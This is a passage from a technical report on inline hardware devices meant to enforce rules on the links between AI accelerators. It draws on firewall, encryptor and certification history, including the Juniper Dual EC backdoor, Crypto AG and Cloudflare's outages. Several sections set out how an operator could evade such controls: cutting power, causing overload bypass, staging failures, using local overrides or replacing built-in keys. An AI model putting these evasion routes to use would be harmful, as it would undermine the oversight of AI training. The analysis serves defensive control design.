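The links between AI accelerators should have fewer ambiguities of this kind, because one manufacturer often designs both ends and the specification can forbid anything that can be read two ways. But a ban may not be enough. The standard for IPv6, the current version of the internet protocol, has forbidden overlapping fragments since 2017, yet Aubard and colleagues cite tests in which none of the operating systems fully complied.

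Interpreting the data is a bigger difficulty, because its meaning depends on the receiving program, which a device on the link doesn't have. Ptacek and Newsham's argument about missing information is therefore at least as strong for a device that tries to recognize a training run.

### Traffic the device cannot read

Encryption defeats inspection even when a device interprets every packet correctly. *Fingerprinting Deep Packet Inspection Devices by Their Ambiguities*, a 2025 paper on how inspection devices misread traffic, leaves encrypted tunnels out of its survey because they bypass inspection rather than exploit a misreading. A device without the key can read only a tunnel's outer headers, so it must pass or block the whole tunnel.

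Ordinary web encryption hides the contents of a page but not the name of the website, which China's national firewall uses to decide what to block. A new extension called encrypted server name indication (ESNI) hid the name as well, so the censors had to either block these connections or let them through unchecked. In August 2020, researchers from the University of Maryland and two groups that study Chinese censorship, iYouPort and Great Firewall Report, documented that the firewall was dropping connections that used ESNI, whatever site they led to. This caused little collateral damage because few connections used the extension. Blocking all encrypted web traffic would have cut off most of the web.

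The alternative is to give the device the keys, as companies do with firewalls that decrypt employees' web traffic. The firewall then holds everyone's plaintext, which makes it a more valuable target. The keys also don't help if the two endpoints add a second layer of encryption inside the first. Handley and colleagues concede that a device between two endpoints can do little to stop hidden communication when an attacker controls both.

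If an AI operator encrypts the links between its chips, a device without the keys could still enforce a list of allowed endpoints or a byte quota. To enforce any rule about the content, the device would need the keys, and it would then be on the red (plaintext) side of the encryption.

### ScreenOS

Ptacek and Newsham expected a smart intruder to attack the monitor first. An intruder who controls an inline device can read the traffic, change it or switch off the rules, and the device will still look normal.

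In December 2015 the American manufacturer Juniper Networks announced that it had found unauthorized code in ScreenOS, the operating system of its NetScreen firewalls. These devices also encrypted traffic between offices over virtual private networks (VPNs). *A Systematic Analysis of the Juniper Dual EC Incident*, by Checkoway, Cohney and colleagues, describes two flaws. One let an outsider log in as an administrator, and the other let an eavesdropper decrypt VPN traffic without accessing the device.

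The eavesdropping flaw depended on Dual EC, a random number generator designed by the NSA. A VPN's keys come from random numbers, so anyone who can predict the numbers can work out the keys. Dual EC uses two public points on an elliptic curve, *P* and *Q*. At each step it multiplies its secret state *s* by *Q* to get an output and by *P* to get the next state. Normally nobody can calculate *sP* from *sQ*. But someone who chose the points so that *P* = *dQ*, and kept *d*, can multiply the output by *d* to get *d*(*sQ*) = *s*(*dQ*) = *sP*. This is the next state, from which they can calculate every later output.

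Juniper had used a *Q* of its own, and the intruders replaced it with theirs. According to *Where Did I Leave My Keys?*, an article on the same research, they changed only a few constants. Juniper had said in 2013 that a second generator processed Dual EC's output before use, which would have prevented the attack. The researchers found that a programming error had kept the second generator from running in the default configuration since 2008. Anyone who knew the *d* for Juniper's original *Q* could therefore have decrypted the traffic for years before the break-in, although it isn't known whether anyone did.

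The intruders altered the software in 2012 and again in 2014, and the first change went unnoticed for about three years. According to CyberScoop, nobody has publicly confirmed who was responsible. A Bloomberg investigation, excerpted on the BreachExchange mailing list, attributed the 2012 change to APT 5, a hacking group linked to the Chinese government, citing two people involved in Juniper's inquiry and an internal document. The customers at risk included telecommunications companies and US military agencies, according to The Star's *Juniper breach mystery starts to clear with new details on hackers* (2021).

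In a letter to the US senator Ron Wyden, Juniper Networks (2020) maintained that Dual EC had neither caused nor aided the intrusion. That may be true of how the intruders got into Juniper's systems, but replacing a few constants gave them the ability to decrypt traffic only because the generator made it possible. *Where Did I Leave My Keys?* compares Dual EC to an "exceptional access" system, which lets an authorized party such as the police read encrypted data. Juniper's intruders replaced the constants so that their own key would work, whereas critics of such systems usually worry that someone will steal the authorized party's key.

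### ArcaneDoor and other attacks on edge devices

In 2024, Cisco disclosed a spying campaign against its firewalls, which it named ArcaneDoor. Dark Reading's *Cisco Zero-Days Anchor 'ArcaneDoor' Cyber-Espionage Campaign* reports that a state-sponsored group used two previously unknown flaws to install two custom backdoors on several governments' networks. The group returned in 2025 and attacked firewalls that had web-based VPN services turned on, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *ArcaneDoor Threat Actor Resurfaces in Continued Attacks Against Cisco Firewalls*.

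Cisco released fixes in September 2025, but they didn't always remove the intruders. In April 2026 Cisco (2026) warned that the group could stay on a device through the upgrade by hiding in the base operating system underneath the firewall software. Paganini (2026), in *CISA reports persistent FIRESTARTER backdoor on Cisco ASA device in federal network*, describes a firewall at a US federal agency where the backdoor survived the patches. Remotely updated AI controls could have the same problem, since a compromised device might report the new version number while still running the intruder's code.

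Attacks on edge devices have become much more common. In the 2025 edition of Verizon's annual study of data breaches, edge devices and VPNs made up 22% of the targets when attackers exploited software flaws, up from 3% a year earlier, according to ASIS International. SecurityWeek's *Verizon DBIR Flags Major Patch Delays on VPNs, Edge Appliances* reports that owners fully patched barely half of the exploited flaws in such equipment, taking a median of 32 days. In the 2026 edition, attackers got in through software flaws of all kinds in 31% of breaches, more than through stolen credentials for the first time, according to Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026).

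The US government has responded with a series of orders to its civilian agencies. Help Net Security's *CISA orders US federal agencies to replace unsupported edge devices* reports that a February 2026 directive gives them 18 months to remove all edge devices that manufacturers no longer support, and two years to set up a process for continually finding more. In June, CISA told agencies to prioritize patches by real-world risk instead of by standard severity scores.

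The Hacker News' *CISA Flags Exploited Cisco, Citrix, Fortinet Flaws* (2026) reports a September 12 deadline for patching flaws that attackers were already using. Paganini's *U.S. CISA adds Check Point, Arista VeloCloud Orchestrator, and F5 BIG-IP APM* (2026) reports that later that month CISA added flaws in products from three more manufacturers to its list of exploited flaws. One of those products, Arista's VeloCloud Orchestrator, manages a fleet of network devices from one place. In October CISA urged Citrix customers to patch another set of flaws.

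These figures don't apply equally to every inline device, because most of the equipment they cover runs a lot of software and accepts connections from the internet. A data diode with no software gives an attacker far less to exploit, and a device on a cable inside a data center would be harder for outsiders to reach. But CISA, as quoted by SANS, attributes the attacks to edge devices' "extensive reach into an organization's network". A device that carries an AI developer's unencrypted model would be at least as attractive a target.

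### Crypto AG

Patching could not have helped the customers of Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold encryption machines to the governments of more than 120 countries. In 1970 the CIA and West Germany's foreign intelligence service secretly bought the company and had it sell machines whose encryption they could break. The German service left in the 1990s, and the CIA stayed until 2018. The Washington Post and the German broadcaster ZDF revealed the operation in February 2020, drawing on the agencies' internal histories.

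The machines appeared to work, because they encrypted messages that a matching machine could decrypt. A buyer could not detect the weakness by using them, since breakable ciphertext can look just as random as strong ciphertext. Even suspicion did not always end a buyer's purchases. Iran arrested one of the company's salesmen in 1992 and held him for nine months but, according to the CIA's history, soon resumed buying the equipment.

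### A fleet of identical controls

If governments required the same inline control on every large AI cluster, a single flaw could expose all of them. An intruder might steal models from several developers at once, or hide a forbidden training run. If the control halts a cluster when it detects a violation, an attacker could also sabotage the cluster by faking one. Ptacek and Newsham warned of a similar attack, in which forged traffic makes a monitor block an innocent computer.

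The operator would worry that the device was another Crypto AG machine, built to spy for the verifier. A diode and a strict censor on the device's reports would limit what it could send out, but they wouldn't help with the verifier's worry that somebody had altered the device so that it always reported compliance.

Both sides could take random devices apart and compare them with an approved design. If someone has tampered with 1% of a large fleet, checking 300 devices gives about a 95% chance of finding at least one altered unit. Such checks would not have exposed Crypto AG or the changes to ScreenOS, because the weakness was in the manufacturer's own product and every unit would have matched the approved design. The two sides would have to analyze the design itself to find a flaw like that, which is possible only if the device is small enough to meet Anderson's third requirement.

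They could also put two devices from different manufacturers in series, so that forbidden traffic would get through only if both failed. But either device could then stop the link, and an intruder who wanted to steal unencrypted data would have two devices to try.

The mechanism for changing the rules needs the most protection. The early flexHEG memo envisages rule updates, and each device would need a built-in key to check that an update is genuine. Requiring signatures from both the operator and the verifier would make one stolen signing key useless on its own, but it would not stop an intruder who could replace the built-in keys, as Juniper's intruders replaced *Q*. Manufacturers could fix those keys permanently in the hardware, but then a leak of enough of the matching signing keys would mean replacing every device.

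## What happens when an inline device fails or slows traffic?

An inline device that fails either stops the traffic on its link (fail-closed) or lets it pass unchecked (fail-open). Encryptors fail closed because plaintext must never get out. Owners of intrusion prevention systems usually let them fail open because they fear an outage more than a few minutes without inspection. An operator could disable a fail-open control on AI chips by breaking it, while a single broken fail-closed device could halt a training run on 100,000 chips.

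### Relays, heartbeats and fail-to-wire ports

A device without power can't forward anything, so failing open requires extra hardware. Citrix's *Ethernet Bypass* describes simple hardware for copper cables. When the power fails, a relay closes and joins the input port to the output port, so the appliance acts like a plain cable. Any other hardware or software failure also closes the relay, which stays closed after a restart until the appliance is fully ready. On optical fiber, a switch that needs no power in its bypass position does the same. Manufacturers call ports with this feature "fail-to-wire".

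Some owners use a separate bypass switch, which tests the inspection device with small "heartbeat" packets. Net Optics' *iBypass HD User Manual* explains that the switch sends them out through one port and checks that they return through the other. If they don't return within a set time and number of retries, the switch routes traffic around the device. It keeps sending heartbeats and resumes inspection when they return. An overloaded device can also fail to return them, according to Telnet Networks' *Deploying inline intrusion prevention systems IPS with bypass switches*, so heavy traffic alone can trigger the bypass. The owner can instead configure the switch to cut the link when heartbeats fail.

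Cisco's firewalls have a software setting for failures of Snort, the inspection program, and a separate hardware bypass for power cuts and certain other failures. According to Cisco's *Snort Fail Open vs. Hardware Bypass*, a Snort failure does not trigger the hardware bypass. Cisco lists a crash, a reboot, an upgrade, a loss of power and a manual command among the triggers for the bypass. Anyone who can administer the firewall or unplug it can cause at least one of these.

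### Why encryptors stop and intrusion prevention systems don't

FIPS 140-2, a US government standard for cryptographic equipment quoted in Mozilla's *VE 09*, requires an encryptor to block output after a failed self-test. Juniper's *Understanding FIPS Error States and System Panic* calls the resulting state "system panic". An encryptor that failed open, letting traffic through unencrypted, would irreversibly expose secrets, and it would seldom keep the link working because the encryptor at the other end expects ciphertext. Owners who can't tolerate an interruption install a spare, and General Dynamics Mission Systems' *TACLANE-1G (KG-175G) Encryptor* lists support for redundant failover among that encryptor's features.

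An intrusion prevention system handles mostly harmless traffic, so letting that traffic through unchecked for a while usually does no damage. Fortinet ships its F-Series appliances with their bypass ports set to fail open. Keysight's *Fail Closed, Fail Open, Fail Safe and Failover* (2020) recommends failing open while a team gets used to a new device, then switching to failing closed.

Unplanned outages cost very large companies an average of $300 million a year, according to a survey of 2,000 executives in Splunk's *The Hidden Costs of Downtime 2026* (2026). Slow traffic also puts pressure on administrators. TechCentral.ie's *Firewall admins turning off security to boost performance* covers a 2014 McAfee survey of 504 professionals, 32% of whom admitted having turned off security filtering at some point, most often intrusion prevention. Goldin, in *Protecting network performance is as essential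 as securing the network*, reports a SANS survey in which 86% used inline devices but 48% turned on half or fewer of the available features, partly because of performance concerns. These surveys suggest that many owners will give up some enforcement to keep traffic moving, but none measured how many devices fail open, and Splunk and McAfee sell products that address these problems.

The US Defense Department doesn't allow that trade-off on its own networks. Under STIG Viewer's *The IDPS must fail securely in the event of an operational failure* (2017), an intrusion prevention system that can no longer inspect traffic must stop forwarding it or keep enforcing its configured policies. The stated reason is that an attacker may have caused the failure and may then try to break in. The requirement calls for spare devices instead of failing open.

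### Switching off inspection with a heavy load or a restart

Some firewalls deliberately reduce inspection when they are busy. Check Point's *Optimizing IPS* describes a setting called Bypass Under Load, which turns off intrusion prevention when processor or memory use passes a threshold and turns it back on when use falls. In older versions, one overloaded processor core turned off intrusion prevention on every core. Check Point advises using the setting only during initial deployment. An attacker who knows the setting is on can send a flood of harmless traffic before the attack. Operators have also bypassed state-installed internet filters under load.

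*Adaptive IPS*, a Check Point forum post, describes the company's newer design, which disables only the individual checks that use too much processing power. This keeps most of the inspection running, but it may let an attacker disable a chosen check by sending traffic that drives up that check's processing use.

A restart can have longer effects than an overload. According to Cisco's *Configure an Inline Set*, the device by default drops traffic when Snort is too busy but passes it uninspected when Snort is down. Snort goes down when an administrator deploys a configuration that requires a restart. Afterward it inspects only new connections, because it may have missed information it needs to interpret the existing ones. Most existing connections in an office soon end, but connections between AI accelerators can last for much of a training run, so a control with the same design could miss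 weeks of traffic after a restart that takes a few seconds.

### Cloudflare's outages

Cloudflare's servers, located in hundreds of cities, sit between websites and their visitors, blocking attacks and forwarding ordinary requests. In late 2025, errors in its security software stopped ordinary requests too.

*Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025* (Prince, 2025) traces the first outage to a module that scores how likely each request is to come from a bot. The module reads a file of traits, called features, which Cloudflare rebuilds every few minutes and sends to its whole network. That morning the company changed the permissions on a database, and the query that builds the file began to return duplicates. The file grew from its usual 60 or so features to more than 200, the limit the module had set aside memory for, and the software crashed.

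Servers running the newer version of Cloudflare's proxy, the program that handles all requests, returned error pages. Servers on the older version kept working but gave every request a bot score of zero, so customers who blocked bots also blocked many real visitors. At first only part of the database produced bad files, which made the network fail, recover and fail again. Engineers suspected an attack. At 13:05 UTC they reduced the damage by letting two of Cloudflare's own services bypass the newer proxy.

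The first errors appeared between 11:20 and 11:28, most traffic was flowing again by 14:30, and the last services recovered at 17:06. Customers had serious disruption for about three hours and some problems for almost six. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025), a plan published a month later, gives a shorter figure of about two hours and ten minutes.

The second outage came on December 5, while Cloudflare was protecting customers from a newly disclosed flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites. Cloudflare (2025) recounts that engineers were gradually enlarging the buffer that holds requests for inspection. When an internal testing tool couldn't handle the new size, they turned it off through a system that updates every server within seconds. They had never used the switch for disabling rules on this type of rule, and doing so exposed a bug that had been in the older proxy for years.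 Websites that accounted for 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic returned errors for about 25 minutes.

Both outages happened because the software had no workable way to handle a bad file or a missing value, not because anyone had chosen to make it fail closed. *Code Orange* concluded that the proxy should have let traffic through when the bot module failed. In spring 2026, Cloudflare reported that it had finished the work. If a new configuration is unreadable, its systems now keep using the last good one, which the company calls "fail stale". If no good one is available, each product fails open or closed depending on whether reduced protection is better than no service. Bot scoring now fails open. Cloudflare also sends most configuration changes to a small part of the network first and automatically rolls them back if something breaks.

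Cloudflare continued to have outages for other reasons. One on February 20, 2026 involved the system that announces customers' internet addresses (Cloudflare, 2026). The company had been trying to remove risky manual steps from that system as part of the same program.

A control that fails closed can also push users to bypass it. After the November outage, Krebs on Security (2025) published questions for affected organizations to ask themselves, including who had approved emergency routing changes and whether temporary workarounds had become permanent.

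### One failure every ten hours

Suppose an AI cluster has 100,000 inline devices, one per accelerator, and each has a mean time between failures of one million hours, or 114 years. A device will fail somewhere in the cluster about once every ten hours (1,000,000 ÷ 100,000).

A million hours between failures is a demanding target for an inspection device, which has more parts and software that can fail than a cable does. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) cites figures from Alibaba, where 0.057% of the links between network cards and switches fail each month, or about one failure per link every 1.3 million hours. *MCCL* (2026) cites a less optimistic estimate for the same kind of link, a mean life of five years. At that rate, 100,000 devices would have a failure every 26 minutes on average.

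If the devices protected 100,000 separate offices, each failure would disconnect only one office. But in synchronous training, all the accelerators have to finish each step together, so one missing accelerator can stop the whole job. The job then has to restart from its last checkpoint, a saved copy of its state.

Large training runs already fail often. In *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026) estimate that Meta's systems would fail every 18 minutes with that many GPUs and take up to 10 minutes to recover, leaving 44% of the time for useful training. The inline devices would add one failure to the 33 already expected every ten hours. Another 10-minute stop would take up 1.7% of the total time, but almost 4% of the useful training time. That loss is larger than the 1–2% cost increase that Petrie and Aarne guessed developers would consider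 a significant burden, even before counting the price of the devices.

Meta divides the cluster into groups so that the others can keep training while one recovers. Salpekar and colleagues report that this cuts the stall to 3 minutes and raises useful time to 80%. The inline devices would then reduce the run's output by only about 0.6%.

The effect also depends on where the devices are. *Resilient AI Supercomputer Networking using MRC and SRv6* (Araujo, Chow et al., 2026) describes OpenAI and Microsoft clusters in which each network card splits its traffic among four or eight links to different switches. Failures between switches barely affect training, because the cards send data over other paths within microseconds. When a faulty optical part at a switch repeatedly cut links to three active servers, a run on 50,000 GPUs slowed by about 25% for a minute and then recovered. But if the optical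 part on a network card cuts out, the card loses all its links and the connections fail. An inline device there would need to be exceptionally reliable. If each of eight links had its own device, one could fail with much less harm, but there would be 800,000 devices and a failure every 75 minutes.

A fail-open device might still interrupt the run, since a link can drop briefly while a bypass takes over. Office users would hardly notice a delay of 100 to 300 milliseconds, but it could slow a large GPU cluster. *NVIDIA Spectrum-X* (2026) simulated a cluster of 256,000 GPUs. When a network card took 100 milliseconds to shift traffic away from a failed link, the slowest data exchanges took 53% longer. At 300 milliseconds they took 260% longer, although the simulated links failed unusually often.

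Devices that slow down can be worse than ones that stop, because they are harder to find. The whole job can go only as fast as its slowest transfer, and *MCCL* cites evidence that slowdowns from network congestion last 72 minutes on average. Even a complete failure can be hard to recognize. In the training run that the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes, broken network cards left the job hanging until a watchdog program killed it.

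### Which remedies work against the operator?

An operator who wants to escape a control can cut its power, overload it or send it a bad configuration. A remedy designed only for accidents may make escape easier.

A redundant pair puts a standby device on a second path to take over if the first fails. Fortinet's *system fail open* recommends this over failing open for its web firewalls. In a fleet of 100,000 pairs, with a day to replace each broken device, both devices in a pair would fail by accident about once every 24 years. This assumes that failures are independent, but at Cloudflare one bad file crashed servers around the world. An operator could also disable both devices on purpose. If the pair fails closed, the operator loses the link and the controls stay enforced. Redundancy adds almost no protection against such an attack if the pair fails open.

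A local override lets staff restore traffic after a fail-closed device breaks. Cloudflare found that its own security systems had kept engineers from the tools they needed, so it created backup access to 18 key services and practiced using it with more than 200 employees. That is sensible when a company trusts its staff, but on an AI control, an override that the operator's staff could use alone would let the operator turn the control off. Managers would have a strong reason to do so, because far more revenue would depend on each link than on a link in an office. Requiring an independent inspector's approval as well would preserve enforcement, but the link might stay down until the inspector responds.

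A tamper-evident log doesn't preserve enforcement when a device fails open, although it may expose the operator later. Each log entry can include a hash of the previous one, so a deleted entry leaves a visible break. A device without power can't write entries, so the verifier would have to treat any gap as time without inspection. The fleet in the example should have about 876 accidental failures a year, give or take 30, so an operator could stage a few dozen more without making the total look suspicious. Staged failures would be easier to spot if they were concentrated on one group of chips.

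Grace periods come in two kinds. In the first, a device that loses contact with the verifier can keep enforcing its last valid rules for a while, like Cloudflare's "fail stale". Enforcement continues as long as the device works and the old rules are still acceptable. In the second, traffic passes unchecked until somebody replaces a broken device. An operator could exploit this by breaking devices repeatedly.

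A yearly cap on unchecked time would limit that abuse. If each of the 876 accidental failures took a day to repair, the fleet would need about 21,000 device-hours of unchecked operation a year. After the operator had used those hours, devices could fail closed. An operator who deliberately used the whole allowance could run all 100,000 accelerators unchecked for less than 13 minutes, or 1,000 of them for 21 hours. The bypass hardware would have to enforce the cap without relying on the broken device, so it would need its own clock and power supply, and the same protection against tampering as the device.

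## Who certifies inline security hardware, and what does a certificate prove?

Few buyers can search an encryptor for flaws like those in ScreenOS, so most rely on a certificate from someone who has examined it. A certificate is evidence that one version of a product met a written set of requirements when examiners checked it. Four regimes issue most of the certificates that governments ask for on inline devices, and each regime checks quite different things.

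| Regime | What examiners check | Who decides | How long it takes | Assumed attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSA Type 1 | The whole device, from early design to production | The NSA | A year or more, possibly over four | Foreign intelligence services, with details classified |
| CSfC | A combination of two approved commercial products | The NSA, when the customer registers the system | Months, then a yearly check | Someone who controls the black network |
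| FIPS 140-3 | The cryptographic part of a product | US and Canadian agencies, after a laboratory's tests | About a year | Depends on the level, and at Level 1 nobody with physical access |
| Common Criteria | The claims in the product's "security target" | A national certification body, after a laboratory's tests | Months to years | From unskilled to highly skilled, depending on the level |

### Type 1: the NSA helps design what it certifies

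The NSA defines a Type 1 product as equipment it has certified for encrypting classified information "when appropriately keyed", according to AFCEA, an association for military communications professionals. Because of that condition, the certificate doesn't cover compromised keys, so John Walker's sale of keys would not have contradicted a certificate for the KW-7.

The NSA gets involved long before the final test. Its *Commercial COMSEC Evaluation Program*, a web page from around 2012, describes a business relationship in which the agency and a manufacturer develop a product together. Manufacturers apply with a questionnaire, and the NSA spends its limited resources on products that many government users would want. When a contractor instead builds equipment for a single program, such as a satellite, guidance from the Aerospace Corporation calls for a formal agreement under which the NSA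 and the customer's program manager set the security requirements, and the NSA evaluates the equipment.

Early involvement lets the evaluators change a design while it is still easy to change. It also means the NSA judges designs it helped to shape, and outsiders can't check its judgment. Curtiss-Wright's *Data-At-Rest Encryption Series* (2023), a white paper from a manufacturer of military electronics, covers only the public part of the process because much of the information about Type 1 is classified. An American commander can accept this arrangement, since the NSA works for the same government and wants the same secrets kept.

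The rules also require manufacturers to account for sensitive parts and keys during production, ship finished devices only by authorized means and record each transfer. This makes it harder to swap or alter a device on its way to the rack, which examining the design can't prevent.

Public records of how long certification takes are patchy. Munoz (2020) reported in *Jane's International Defence Review* that, in June 2020, General Dynamics expected a final decision on its TACLANE-ES10 within three months. The NSA had spent the previous year on initial reviews of the encryptor's concept, design and software. The ES10 had its certificate by October 2023, so certification took between one year and a little over four. The larger ES400 still has no publicly confirmed certificate four and a half years after its contract. Nvidia releases a new generation of data center accelerators roughly every year,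 so a control for AI links that took that long to certify would be certified for links several generations old.

### CSfC: two layers of commercial encryption

Commercial Solutions for Classified (CSfC) is the NSA's faster alternative to certifying a special device. The agency publishes designs called capability packages, which customers build from products already on the market. The package for connecting separate sites is Multi-Site Connectivity, version 1.3.0, dated March 27, 2026.

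The package uses two encrypted tunnels, one inside the other. Data starts on the red network as plaintext. An inner encryptor encrypts it and passes it to the gray network, which carries data with one layer of encryption. An outer encryptor adds the second layer and sends the result across the black network, which may be the public internet. Two devices at the other site remove the layers in reverse order. An attacker on the black network therefore has to defeat the outer encryptor to reach the gray network, and then defeat the inner one.

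Both products must come from the NSA's list of approved components. A product generally needs a Common Criteria evaluation and validated cryptography to get on the list, so CSfC depends partly on the two other public regimes. The customer registers the finished system with the NSA and must revalidate it every year. The NSA considers systems for Top Secret data case by case. General Dynamics Mission Systems' *Test Your Knowledge* reports that design takes several months and registration takes even longer, but the company sells the competing Type 1 devices and has an interest in making CSfC look slow.

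The case for CSfC is that two ordinary products can protect a secret that neither could safely protect alone. Suppose each layer has a 5% chance of containing an exploitable flaw at any given time. If the flaws are unrelated, both layers are exploitable at once only 0.25% of the time. But if a fifth of each layer's risk comes from a shared component, such as a software library, the figure rises to about 1.2%, almost five times as high.

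If the flaws in two layers are unrelated, the chance that an attacker can break both is the chance of breaking one multiplied by the chance of breaking the other. But the effort required only adds up, because an attacker who has found a flaw in each product can use one and then the other. Guessing both keys would also take only about twice as long as guessing one, because the inner tunnel has a recognizable header that would reveal when the attacker had guessed the outer key.

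The NSA tries to keep flaws in the inner and outer encryptors unrelated by requiring that they come from different manufacturers, neither of which owns the other. It makes an exception when it has decided that two products from one manufacturer are independent enough. But different brands are only weak evidence of independence, because manufacturers often use the same open-source code. Hurst (2026), in *When can regulated systems move to post-quantum cryptography?*, points out that one program may contain several copies of the OpenSSL encryption library, and that customers who can't rebuild the program depend on the manufacturer to explain what each copy does.

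The two products share some risks even if they have no code in common. Both tunnels use algorithms from the same NSA-approved set, so a mathematical weakness in one algorithm could affect both. An administrator with access to both devices could also open both tunnels.

### FIPS 140-3: the cryptographic module

FIPS 140-3 is a US standard for the part of a product that performs encryption, called the cryptographic module. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and Canada's cybersecurity agency jointly run the program that validates modules against the standard. According to NIST's *Cryptographic Module Validation Program*, an independent laboratory tests the module, then the program reviews the results and issues a certificate, usually valid for five years. US agencies must treat data encrypted by an unvalidated module as plaintext.

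The standard has four levels, which differ most in physical protection:

- Level 1 requires approved algorithms and self-tests but no special physical protection, so ordinary software can qualify.
- Level 2 adds seals or coatings that show when somebody has opened the device.
- Level 3 requires an enclosure that resists opening, and a device that erases its keys if somebody removes a cover.
- Level 4 surrounds the module with sensors that detect an attempt to get in from any direction, and also protects it against abnormal voltages and temperatures.

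To test hardware, the laboratory attacks samples of the product. Its staff may try to lift a seal without leaving a trace or get through an enclosure without triggering the alarm. According to Encryption Consulting, a security firm, FIPS 140-3 added tests at the higher levels for non-invasive attacks, in which someone learns a key by measuring, for example, how much power a chip uses.

Many certificates cover much less than this. NIST lists the Go Cryptographic Module, a library for programs written in Go, at Level 1 until November 2031 and marks physical and non-invasive security as not applicable. The certificate holds only when the module runs in its approved mode, and it offers no assurance about keys from outside the module. A manufacturer could build such a library into an inline device and truthfully advertise validated cryptography even if nobody had tested the enclosure.

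A certificate also doesn't show that a device will keep working. CMVP's *FIPS 140-2 Consolidated Validation Certificate*, from the same program under the previous standard, states that nobody has tested the products' reliability and that the agencies offer no warranty.

Most of the time it takes to get a certificate is spent waiting. Lawlor (2025) estimated that a typical Level 1 validation takes about a year, including two to four months of testing. According to the *FIPS 140 MIP entry* on the tracking site sec-certs, a security module on Amazon's Nitro cards, which connect the company's cloud servers to the network, spent 377 days in the government's queue. It waited 329 days for a review to start, and the review and corrections took the other 48. Sec-certs also recorded that an Intel network module waited for 250 of its 341 days.

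Waits for FIPS 140-3 certificates used to be longer, and Corsec's *Resolution on the CMVP’s FIPS 140 Queue* shows the average rising from 647 days in October 2023 to 728 in May 2024. The CMVP then began to issue interim certificates, valid for two years, to modules that had been waiting since before 2024. It is also automating part of its work, as Celi, Calis and colleagues (2026) describe. By November 30, 2026, NIST's *Modules In Process List* was down to 181 modules, including a Ciena modem that encrypts optical links, Cisco routers with MACsec, and the software for Fortinet's FortiGate firewalls.

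### The September 2026 deadline

The backlog became a bigger problem as the older standard, FIPS 140-2, neared its end. NIST had stopped accepting new modules under it in April 2022. According to *FIPS 140-2 Sunset* (Ivezic, 2026), agencies could put FIPS 140-2 modules into new systems through September 21, 2026, the day all remaining certificates were due to move to a "Historical" list.

Historical status is less severe than revocation. NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Transition Effort* says agencies may keep using modules with historical status, and may buy more of them, for existing systems. Nobody can use a revoked certificate to show compliance, as the US Election Assistance Commission explained in a ruling on voting machines (EAC, 2026). The change on September 21 did not make any device less secure, but manufacturers without a newer certificate could lose sales for new systems.

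FedRAMP, the US program that approves cloud services for government use, counted 285 modules under review and 234 in laboratories in July 2026. It let providers whose replacement module was still waiting for a certificate switch to a different module that already had one, keep their old module, or start using the new one early. FedRAMP refused to recommend any of these options, but it required providers that chose either of the last two to record the decision as an open vulnerability.

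Some buyers set their own dates for requiring active certificates. From January 1, 2027, EAC's *Use of “Historical” FIPS modules* (2026) requires one for the cryptography in voting systems that manufacturers submit for testing under the current guidelines.

### Common Criteria: a high level for a narrow claim

A Common Criteria evaluation can cover a whole product, but only for the claims in its security target. The manufacturer usually writes this document, which lists what the product protects, the threats it resists, and the assumptions made about its surroundings. A laboratory tests the claims, and a national body issues the certificate.

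The evaluation assurance level, from EAL1 to EAL7, measures how thoroughly the laboratory checked the product. At EAL1 the laboratory mostly tests whether the product behaves as described. At EAL4 it also examines the design and some of the source code, and EAL7 requires a mathematical model of the design. Higher levels also assume stronger attackers. Laboratories score an attack by how much time, skill, inside knowledge, access and equipment it needs, and a product has to resist only low-scoring attacks at EAL2 but very demanding ones at EAL7.

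A product's Evaluation Assurance Level (EAL) doesn't measure how much security its vendor claims. Data diodes can reach EAL7 because their vendors' main claim is that data flows one way, and evaluators can check that almost completely. Windows 2000 received an EAL4 certificate in 2002, but the requirements it met were for sites whose users were not hostile. A buyer who looked only at the level might have concluded that Windows could withstand a determined attacker.

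Protection profiles address part of this problem by setting standard requirements for each type of product, such as firewalls, so manufacturers can't leave out the difficult ones. The US certification body now evaluates products against these profiles instead of awarding EALs. Profiles make products easier to compare, but they usually require much less examination of the design than a high EAL does. A shared profile for AI link controls would stop manufacturers from choosing easy claims, but somebody would first have to define a forbidden training run.

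### A self-test that weakened the keys

808bits' *FIPS 140-3 is not a security guarantee, and auditors know it* (2026), an unsigned blog post, describes how meeting FIPS 140-2 made a product worse. The YubiKey FIPS is a small device that employees plug into a computer to prove their identity. The standard required it to test itself at power-up, and in some versions the tests left predictable data in the memory that supplied its first random numbers. Some of the signatures it then made were so weak that an attacker who collected several could work out the private key. The ordinary, uncertified model didn't have this flaw. Yubico, the manufacturer, disclosed the problem in 2019 and replaced the affected devices.

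Even the most thorough evaluations miss flaws. In 2024 Thomas Roche, a researcher at the French company NinjaLab, showed that chips from the German manufacturer Infineon leaked secret keys through faint radio signals. He called the attack EUCLEAK. The flaw went unnoticed for 14 years and through about 80 high-level Common Criteria evaluations. An attacker needed the device and specialized equipment, which would be hard for an ordinary thief to get but not for the owner of an AI data center.

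### Patching a certified device

A validation applies only to an exact version of a module in an exact configuration, as 808bits stresses. When somebody finds a flaw, the owner may have to choose between a patched version without a certificate and a certified version with a known flaw. A new validation takes about a year, while owners of edge devices in the Verizon study described earlier took a median of 32 days to install patches. On November 30, 2026, Check Point had two successive versions of its firewall software, R82.10 and R82.20, in the FIPS queue at once. The program does have ways to update a certificate after a security fix or other change, according to Lawlor.

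Many products also depend on a certificate held by another organization. OpenSSL released a version with post-quantum algorithms in April 2025 and received the certificate about 19 months later, in November 2026. Hurst notes that each manufacturer must then add the validated version to its own product and test it. A product that runs on an operating system the laboratory never tested falls outside the tested configuration.

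Manufacturers can reduce these delays by limiting the module to code that rarely changes. They can then fix a login page or add a network feature without another validation. But the certificate covers less of the product, and a flaw in the login page could give an attacker control of the device without touching anything the laboratory examined.

The rules in an AI control would change more often than the cryptography. If the rules were simple data, such as a byte quota or a list of allowed endpoints, examiners could certify the program that enforces them once, and the certificate would cover every value the program accepts. They would have to examine each new rule separately if it were itself a program, as in the early flexHEG memo.

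### Replacing an algorithm in certified hardware

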